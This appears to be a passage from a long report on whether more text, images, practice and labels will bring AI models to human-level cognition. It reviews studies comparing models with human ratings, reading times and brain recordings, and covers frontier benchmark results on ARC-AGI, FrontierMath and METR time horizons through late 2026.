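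Practice can therefore take a model beyond the examples it has read, but so far it has worked only when the model had already learned some of the skill from those examples. If the same is true of physical skills that people seldom describe, more practice in text would not make up for what the pretraining data lacks.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think practice should eventually become the main source of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people has produced systems with a wide range of competence. But they argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that this data can't include discoveries nobody has made.

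Silver and Sutton see a related limit in human grading, because a rater who judges an answer by reading it can't reward a good idea she fails to recognise. In 2016, expert commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's best moves for a mistake. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences, so a cake recipe would be graded by how the cake tastes. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the aim as systems that learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations.

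"The Era of Experience" contains no new experiment, and VentureBeat calls it "conceptual and forward-looking". Its best evidence comes from games and from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that the essay's argument builds on AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking every step. AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo.

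The argument is mainly about surpassing people. A system capped near human knowledge could still match human scores on most tasks, and if that is all optimists mean by human-level cognition, the cap is no objection to their view. The cap is also not strict, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, and a model can combine what many specialists know. The argument is more of a problem for optimists where human skill was never written down, or where people improve by seeing the results of what they do.

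#### When success is hard to check

Those are often the areas where trial and error is slowest. A chess program can play hundreds of games in minutes, but if a model advises tenants on whether to sue, each case takes months and nobody can replay it with different advice. Because luck also affects the outcome, a researcher would need nearly 400 cases with each kind of advice to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent.

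Developers can use a rubric or a simulation instead, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success, and the model learns to meet that standard. Even in arithmetic, a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues reduced this by also rewarding correct steps. A program could check the steps because the researchers had generated the problems themselves, but no program can check every step of a legal argument.

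Human judgement still seems hard to replace here, since AI companies would have little reason to pay attorneys $400 an hour if an automatic checker could do the work. They may need fewer attorneys later. Some researchers expect simulated environments to replace part of human feedback, and in July Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments.

Cheng and colleagues found that practice on checkable problems does not reliably improve a model's judgement elsewhere. If it did, developers would not need experts or simulations. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many tasks outside mathematics, one got better and the other got worse.

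## Comparing models with human judgements and brain recordings

To investigate whether a model processes information as people do, which its test scores don't show, researchers give people and models the same words, sentences or pictures and measure how closely their responses agree. Some of these comparisons also test what a model can learn from text. For example, researchers can ask a model that has only read about lemons to rate their taste, then compare its ratings with those of people who have eaten them.

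### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose people rate a hundred things by how strongly they experience them through smell, and a model rates the same things. Researchers can rank the things by each set of ratings and calculate the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. This correlation depends only on order, so placing "coffee" above "window" counts in the model's favour even if all its ratings are too high.

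Another method, representational similarity analysis, compares how similar pairs of items are for people and for a network. People judge pasta to be more like noodles than like roses, and a network's internal values are also more alike for some pairs than for others. The method correlates the two sets of similarities. It can also compare a brain scan with a network that has thousands of values, because each set contains one number for each pair.

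People also disagree with one another, so a correlation of 0.6 with their judgements may be poor for one question and close to the best possible for another. Careful studies therefore report a ceiling, meaning how closely one person, or one group of people, agrees with another.

Even perfect agreement between a model and people would not prove that they use the same process. A person may call lemons sour because she remembers the taste, while a model may do so because the two words often occur together. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite work in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations differed. A difference between models can be more informative than agreement. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that if a text-only model and one with sensory experience represent concepts differently, they can't be equally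 good models of the mind, and new human data could show which is better.

### Ratings of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two public collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

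The team checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of rating | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
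| Body movements (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The models did best on general features and worst on movement, as one would expect if text contains more information about whether a funeral is sad than about which muscles a person uses to kneel. When similarities between words were compared, however, OpenAI's models agreed with people almost as well on the senses as on general features, with correlations about 0.02 lower, while their correlations on movement were about 0.21 lower. For Google's models, correlations on both the senses and movement were more than 0.2 lower than on general features.

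*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the two OpenAI models' correlations with average human ratings.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| How easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

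GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues found that, across all 18 scales, how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in this lead, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, although neither GPT-4 nor Gemini had trained on touch. This makes sense, because a photograph of a hedgehog gives some idea of how it would feel.

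These are only associations, because the models differ in more than their exposure to images. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it did not reach the human standard on any of the senses. Text also contains many clues that an apple is easier to imagine than justice, so some of the increase from 0.26 to 0.91 may come from a better understanding of the question. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. Either the model already had much of the relevant knowledge or it could learn the rest from a few ratings, and neither requires a sense of smell.

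None of the four models had a body, so the gap for movement fits the view that they lack data on actions. But the models date from 2023 or earlier. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that nobody has yet worked out how much hearing or smell would add to language and vision. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. For instance, other studies have found that models can reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives from text.

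### Knowing something and using it

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models on abstract concepts such as justice and art. They asked each model to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 words, using the instructions from an earlier psychological study of people. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a concert and creativity. They sorted the answers into four groups: sensations and movements, emotions and other inner states, social situations, and associations with other words.

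For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each group and correlated the models' shares with people's. The best model's average correlation was 0.37, while the expected correlation between two sets of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words and different groups, the best model scored 0.33 and people 0.91. Models gave more word associations than people and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. The models came from different companies, but their answers were more similar to one another's than to people's.

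Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones on this task. But the researchers also asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including touch, movement and emotion, and here larger models did clearly better. The best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people. Scale therefore improved the models' answers to direct questions about a concept, but not what they produced about it on their own.

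Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that became active for sensory or social words. Strengthening one of these features made a model list more properties of that kind, so the features affect the models' answers.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 probably overstates how unusual the models are. The human figure compares averages over many people, whereas the researchers asked each model ten times. One person asked ten times would also score below 0.97, because she would keep returning to her own memories. Post-training may also contribute to the gap. It teaches models to give informative answers, and "fairness" may seem a more informative reply to "justice" than "the time my brother got the bigger room".

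### Sensory knowledge with and without pictures

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, taste, smell or texture. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. People scored 86 per cent, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent.

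Four of the models that accept images were built from text-only models that the study also tested, so the researchers could compare each with its original.

| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 62.3% | 63.9% |

Adding vision raised scores by 2.3 points on average, while using the larger Qwen2 model without any pictures raised them by 13 points. Scale also made a much bigger difference than images in the training experiments on written spatial problems.

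However, all four vision models started as fully trained language models, and models that receive images late may make little use of them. Another of the team's tests suggests that how a model learns from images matters. It checked whether a network's internal values placed a sensory word such as "little" closer to "small" than to "big". CLIP, which learned from the start by matching pictures with captions, got 75 per cent of the visual words right, more than any other model. It got only 65 per cent of the words for the other senses right, and several text-only models did better on those.

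Most models did worse on questions about vision than on the others. One small Llama model got 38 per cent of the visual questions right and 71 per cent of the rest. The visual questions often require mentally folding or rotating a shape, while the others are about facts that people write down, such as which foods are bitter. The difference may therefore have more to do with reasoning than with the senses.

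A model can also fail because of the way it receives text. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) gave models 50 example sentences sorted by a visible or audible feature, such as a stray capital letter or a rhyme, and asked them to sort new ones. Most text-only models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and larger versions did little better. Lee and Lim attributed this to a lack of sensory experience. But a language model receives each token as a number, without its letters, so the cause could instead be the format of the text. GPT-4o did much better, and Lee and Lim couldn't determine why.

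### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen colour have to learn about it mainly from what others say, because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about it. Studying them can therefore show how much someone can learn about colour from language. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people with little or no vision from birth responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

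Blind people's knowledge of particular colours is less complete. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kim and colleagues in which blind adults had much more difficulty than sighted adults in sorting animals by colour. Blind people can learn about visual properties such as shape and texture from descriptions and by inference. Someone who knows that a heron is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak, but not that it is grey.

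*Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar contrast. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Blind people had learned why things have the colours they do, even when they did not know a particular thing's colour.

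This is good evidence that human-level understanding of colour requires neither sight nor trillions of words, though blind people can learn from their other senses. A language model has no senses, but its training text mentions the colour of bananas thousands of times, so it can easily get more colour facts right than a blind adult. A large amount of text can therefore make up for missing sight on facts that people often write down.

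### Do different types of data lead to the same representation?

Images and text describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of that world, whether they learn from images or text. If the hypothesis is right, the type of data should matter less as models grow.

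The main evidence uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, an image model finds the ten other pictures whose internal values are most similar. A language model does the same with the captions. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / k, averaged over all the pictures

Here k is 10, so a picture of a lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of the image model's ten nearest pictures have captions that are also among the language model's ten nearest. Random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed better with image models, even though neither kind of model had trained on the other's type of data.

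#### How fine the agreement is

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test and got a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, meaning the two lists shared a little over one neighbour in ten. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures.

In a small collection, both models may match a photo of a car with the only other car. In a collection of millions, the image model can pick a car photographed from the same angle and the language model can pick a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

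*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the fall is at least partly due to the collection's size, since the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to the original than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues accept that the larger test is stricter. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable. But pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the strict test. Models of the same type therefore agree on fine distinctions, while models of different types mostly don't.

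More detailed captions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues had a model describe photographs in up to 500 words, but agreement between image and language models stopped rising once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. For broad categories, such as whether dogs are more like wolves than like buses, the correlation between image and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the two image models that agreed least. The differences were larger when the team compared the full ordering of the photographs.

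*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from network size. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so deeper networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Wider networks also inflate many similarity measures. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and measured how high the scores rose by chance.

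After the correction, measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with model size, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models converge on which items are related but much less on the exact distances between them.

#### Whether agreement is still growing

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia pictures and found that recent models with higher scores for knowledge and reasoning agreed with image models less than the earlier trend predicted. The captions may partly explain this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models and found that agreement with an image model correlated more strongly with MMLU scores when the text was careful descriptions written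 by people (0.66) than when it was Wikipedia captions (0.46). The correlation was still 0.59 after a model shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than detail.

Language models' scores on grade-school mathematics showed no clear relation to their agreement with the image model. With good captions, Herbst and colleagues measured agreement of just over 0.3 between image and language models, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same type. They used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so their results support the trend for broad similarities but don't show that the models agree on fine ones.

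*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a network's internal values that most increases the chance of producing that word. These directions largely match between language and vision models after a single rotation. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's internal values for one region of an image, the second model's output changed to name a different object there. Shared structure can therefore affect what a model does, although the second model had learned from text as well as images.

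The evidence favours a limited version of the hypothesis. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images learn similar broad categories, which helps explain why text-only models capture so much information about visible things. The evidence doesn't show that one type of data can replace the other where small visual differences matter.

### Asking a text-only model to imagine

Reading a short caption once may not bring out all the information a language model has about a scene. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, prompted text-only Qwen3 models to imagine seeing what a caption described and to continue writing. The researchers averaged each model's internal values over the 128 tokens it generated and compared them with those of an image model given the picture.

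Asking the model to imagine seeing the scene increased its agreement with the image model, and asking it to imagine hearing the scene increased its agreement with a model trained on sounds. The effect was stronger in larger models. One caption gave only the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". The model first wrote about where people eat it, and its nearest neighbours included a species of lizard. When asked to imagine the scene, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and its neighbours became other plates of food.

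Agreement fell when the team added random visual words to captions, so the words had to fit the scene, and visual vocabulary alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Agreement also fell when the team removed sensory language from the model's continuations.

The practical benefit was small. When a language model answered questions about pictures from written captions, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent. A vision model had written the captions, so the language model still relied on another model to process the images. But the result fits the finding on abstract concepts that models can have sensory knowledge they don't use until a question requires it.

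### Reading times

Comparing models with human reading speed comes closer to testing how people process language from moment to moment. Readers usually spend longer on a word they did not expect. A language model's surprisal for a word is its loss on that word, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability. If the model's expectations resemble a reader's, words with high surprisal should take longer to read.

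Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that in several families of models, the larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. The larger models assigned too little surprisal to names in particular. A large model may have been trained on so much text about a minor politician that it can easily predict her surname from her first name, while most readers would slow down at the surname.

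In a second study that year, Oh and Schuler followed models through training. Most matched human reading times best after about two billion tokens, or roughly 1.6 billion words, and the match got worse as training continued. Those two billion tokens are about eight times what Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood, but less than a ten-thousandth of the text that a large model now receives. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced much of the mismatch to rare words, which larger models predict far more accurately than people do.

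More data and parameters can therefore improve a model's performance while making it less like a human reader. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that lower loss always brings a model's processing closer to a person's. It is not an objection to scaling if human-level cognition means matching people's scores, since a company would have little reason to want a model that is worse at guessing names.

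### Brain recordings

In a typical brain comparison, people look at pictures in a scanner and a network receives the same pictures. Researchers use some of the pictures to learn a formula that predicts activity in one part of the brain from the network's internal values, then test the formula on the rest. If the predictions are good, the network contains much of the information present in that part of the brain.

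Networks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one matches the brain better than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) therefore trained versions of the image network DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. They compared each version with scans that show where brain activity occurs and magnetic recordings that show when.

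Network size, length of training and type of image all affected how closely the networks matched the brain, and these factors reinforced one another. The largest networks, trained longest on everyday photographs, matched best. Networks trained on specialised pictures, such as satellite images, matched less well. Early in training, the networks came to resemble the parts of the brain that first process what the eyes see. They resembled areas at the front of the brain only after much more training.

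Raugel and colleagues' results support both sides of the dispute about data, because more training helped and so did the right type of image. The effect of image type needs some caution, though, because the people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to a network trained on satellite images. A person who had seen only satellite images might also respond unusually to ordinary photographs.

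The evidence on whether adding images makes language models more brain-like is less consistent. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks converge on the same representation, larger models and models trained on several modalities should match brain recordings better. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which some vision-language models matched brain responses to language better than text-only models did, but results varied greatly among the vision-language models. Gröger and colleagues warn that a formula with very many inputs can fit brain data well even if the network is not especially brain-like, and that the choice of measure can change which model comes out best. Both warnings apply to all such work.

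### Centaur

Developers can train a model on records of what people did, instead of waiting for human-like behaviour to emerge from text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote each experiment out in words and created Centaur by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict what a participant would choose next.

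In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better. Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and everything that has happened so far. For people whose data it had not seen, it generally made better predictions than the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It also did well when the researchers changed the story, altered the task or moved to a new subject area. Its internal values predicted human brain activity better after the training than before, although the training included no brain data.

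The improvement on brain data is interesting because Centaur's training can't have produced it directly. But Centaur started from a model that had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so its success doesn't show that training on human choices alone would be enough. The result does suggest that a modest amount of the right data can change how closely a large model resembles people.

Critics doubt that Centaur explains human thought. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall lists of digits far longer than people can normally remember, so it lacks one of the best-known limits of human memory. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some experiments with an instruction to always choose the option labelled J. A person would have obeyed, but in several tasks Centaur still tended to predict the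 choices people had made under the original instructions.

The model may have learned patterns that don't depend on understanding the task, such as people's habit of repeating a choice that was just rewarded. Its predictions were better with the correct instructions, so it did use them to some extent. A psychologist could still use such a model to try out an experiment before recruiting volunteers, as long as she doesn't change the instructions in a way the model ignores.

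## What frontier systems have achieved as their inputs grew

The record of frontier systems, the most capable models at any given time, is evidence about what models can do, whereas reading times and brain recordings are evidence about how they process information. Between early 2025 and December 2026, frontier systems went from failing several tests designed to be hard for them to scoring nearly perfectly. Optimists can fairly claim these results as a success, but the results are much weaker evidence about which input produced the improvement.

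### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of tests, which measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example "extend every line until it hits a red square". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest based on the test, says that people can solve all the tasks without training.

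When Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-2 in a May 2025 paper, the best model solved about 3 per cent of it. The winning entry in that year's contest reached 24 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The contest results of 4 December 2026 were just as high, although entrants had to use open-source AI without internet access. According to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winner scored 91.25 per cent and four teams passed 85.

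ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block turn, guess that the block must match a shape in the corner, and then have to apply the same idea in a harder form on the next level. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, described a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and adapt.

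The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent for that level, and later levels count for more. A system could total 63 per cent by solving every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by solving fewer levels more efficiently, so the total isn't the percentage of games it solved.

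The table lists the scores since the launch. A harness is the software that shows the model each new state of the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for all companies. The last column gives results with memory features that the model's developer provides. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site.

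| Reported | Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

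The best score on the standard harness rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in less than six months. The human baseline may have changed. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's September article uses the median of the people who finished a level. An AI that needs 20 actions scores 25 per cent against a baseline of 10 and 49 per cent against a baseline of 14. But a changed baseline can't explain a rise this large, because a level that no model could finish in March scored zero under either baseline.

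### Mathematics, long tasks and a combined index

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists days or longer. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI rounds this to 98 on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

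The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Removing faulty questions makes a high score easier to reach, but it could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

Reports of AI solving famous open problems have followed. Faisal mentions a proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. 안's *수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, adds that mathematicians now need AI to help them understand the long proofs it produces. Neither report describes an independent check of the two proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that its model took 30 hours to write out the known proof of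 Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, which makes this claim easier to verify.

Competition problems take a person hours at most, but much paid work takes longer, so the research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model try them. It fits a curve to the results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

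METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It puts the doubling time of the horizon since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

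In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half is longer than anything METR has tested. We therefore can't tell from the horizons of the strongest models whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed.

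Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can keep measuring progress after models reach the top score on any one of them. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the index by November 2026. The index is good evidence that progress across many tests has been fast and fairly steady, but its units are arbitrary and no particular value marks the human level, so it doesn't measure how far models are from human-level cognition.

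### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with a second harness. In the standard harness, only the notes Astra chooses to write carry over between moves. The second harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which shortens the older part of a long session so that it still fits. A person who could remember only her written notes between moves would also play worse.

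More reasoning per move helped a great deal when memory was poor. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at its highest. The scores did not rise consistently with reasoning, since it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. With the memory features, every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. The best run with these features also cost less than the best on the standard harness, about $19,000 against $26,000.

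OpenAI had already found the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with the two features on, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the overall score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. That is more than triple, so OpenAI's title presumably refers to another comparison.

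Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. Chollet instead rules out a harness that contains knowledge of the test, but accepts general features that any customer of the company can switch on. That seems the better rule. An earlier experiment with Duke University showed how hand-built help differs from these general features. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had written a special harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's memory features contain no knowledge of the test, so 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing companies.

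The 37-point gain matters to the larger dispute because it came from better memory, with no new examples, labels or parameters. In March a sceptic could reasonably have blamed scores below 1 per cent on something missing from the training data. But at least part of the later models' trouble came from what happened to their reasoning between moves.

### Why the record cannot isolate a cause

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that September that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI put more into graded practice on a smaller model, and better algorithms probably helped too. A chart of the best scores by date therefore doesn't show which input caused an improvement, or even that training compute increased.

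It is an estimate because OpenAI has published neither figure. Developers of closed models now disclose little about their networks' size, compute or data mixture. Outsiders know when a model was released and can test it, but they can't tell how much of an improvement came from more text, more images, more expert labels, longer practice, better tools or a change in the network. Nobody outside the companies can run controlled comparisons like those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues on a frontier model, and the companies have no commercial reason to pay for them.

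ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. Another possible explanation is training aimed at the test. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The company could have paid people to label useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, then rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. This is a guess, but results on another test fit it. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

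Even if the guess is right, the gain on games of that kind is real, and it would count as a success for labelling and graded practice, two of the inputs that optimists name. But some of the gain would then have come from practice on that type of problem, which a person new to the games doesn't need.

Some much smaller systems have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. GPT-3 was 2,300 times larger. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide a search for short rules that explain the example grids, and it solves 13.33 per cent of a public set of puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. The scores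 are on different sets of puzzles, so they can't be compared exactly with the 24 per cent that won in 2025. They do show that a system can get a moderate score on this test without being huge or learning from the contents of the web.

The score in the contest itself rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year when entrants' programs had to run offline. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to a new puzzle before answering it. But entrants also started from better open-source models, and other people had paid for the compute used to train those. The causes of improvement are therefore hard to separate for the cheap systems too.

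The record provides even less evidence about whether the type of data matters. GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the recent Claude and Gemini models all accept images as well as text, and their training included practice as well as reading. There is no equally large model trained only on text to compare them with on these tests. Even if one of them reached human level in every sense, its scores would not show whether the images had been necessary.

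### Skills that small children have

The same models can be weak at things adults don't think of as skills. Li, Gao and colleagues studied this in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024). Psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean simple abilities that appear very early in life and may be innate, such as understanding that a hidden toy still exists. The researchers built a test of 12 such concepts and gave it to 230 models that accept both pictures and text, wording the instructions in 11 different ways.

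The models did worse on low-level abilities than on high-level ones, although children acquire the low-level ones first. Larger models were clearly better at the high-level abilities, but size helped less or not at all with the low-level ones. This is some of the best evidence for the view that more of the same inputs will leave models short of human-level cognition.

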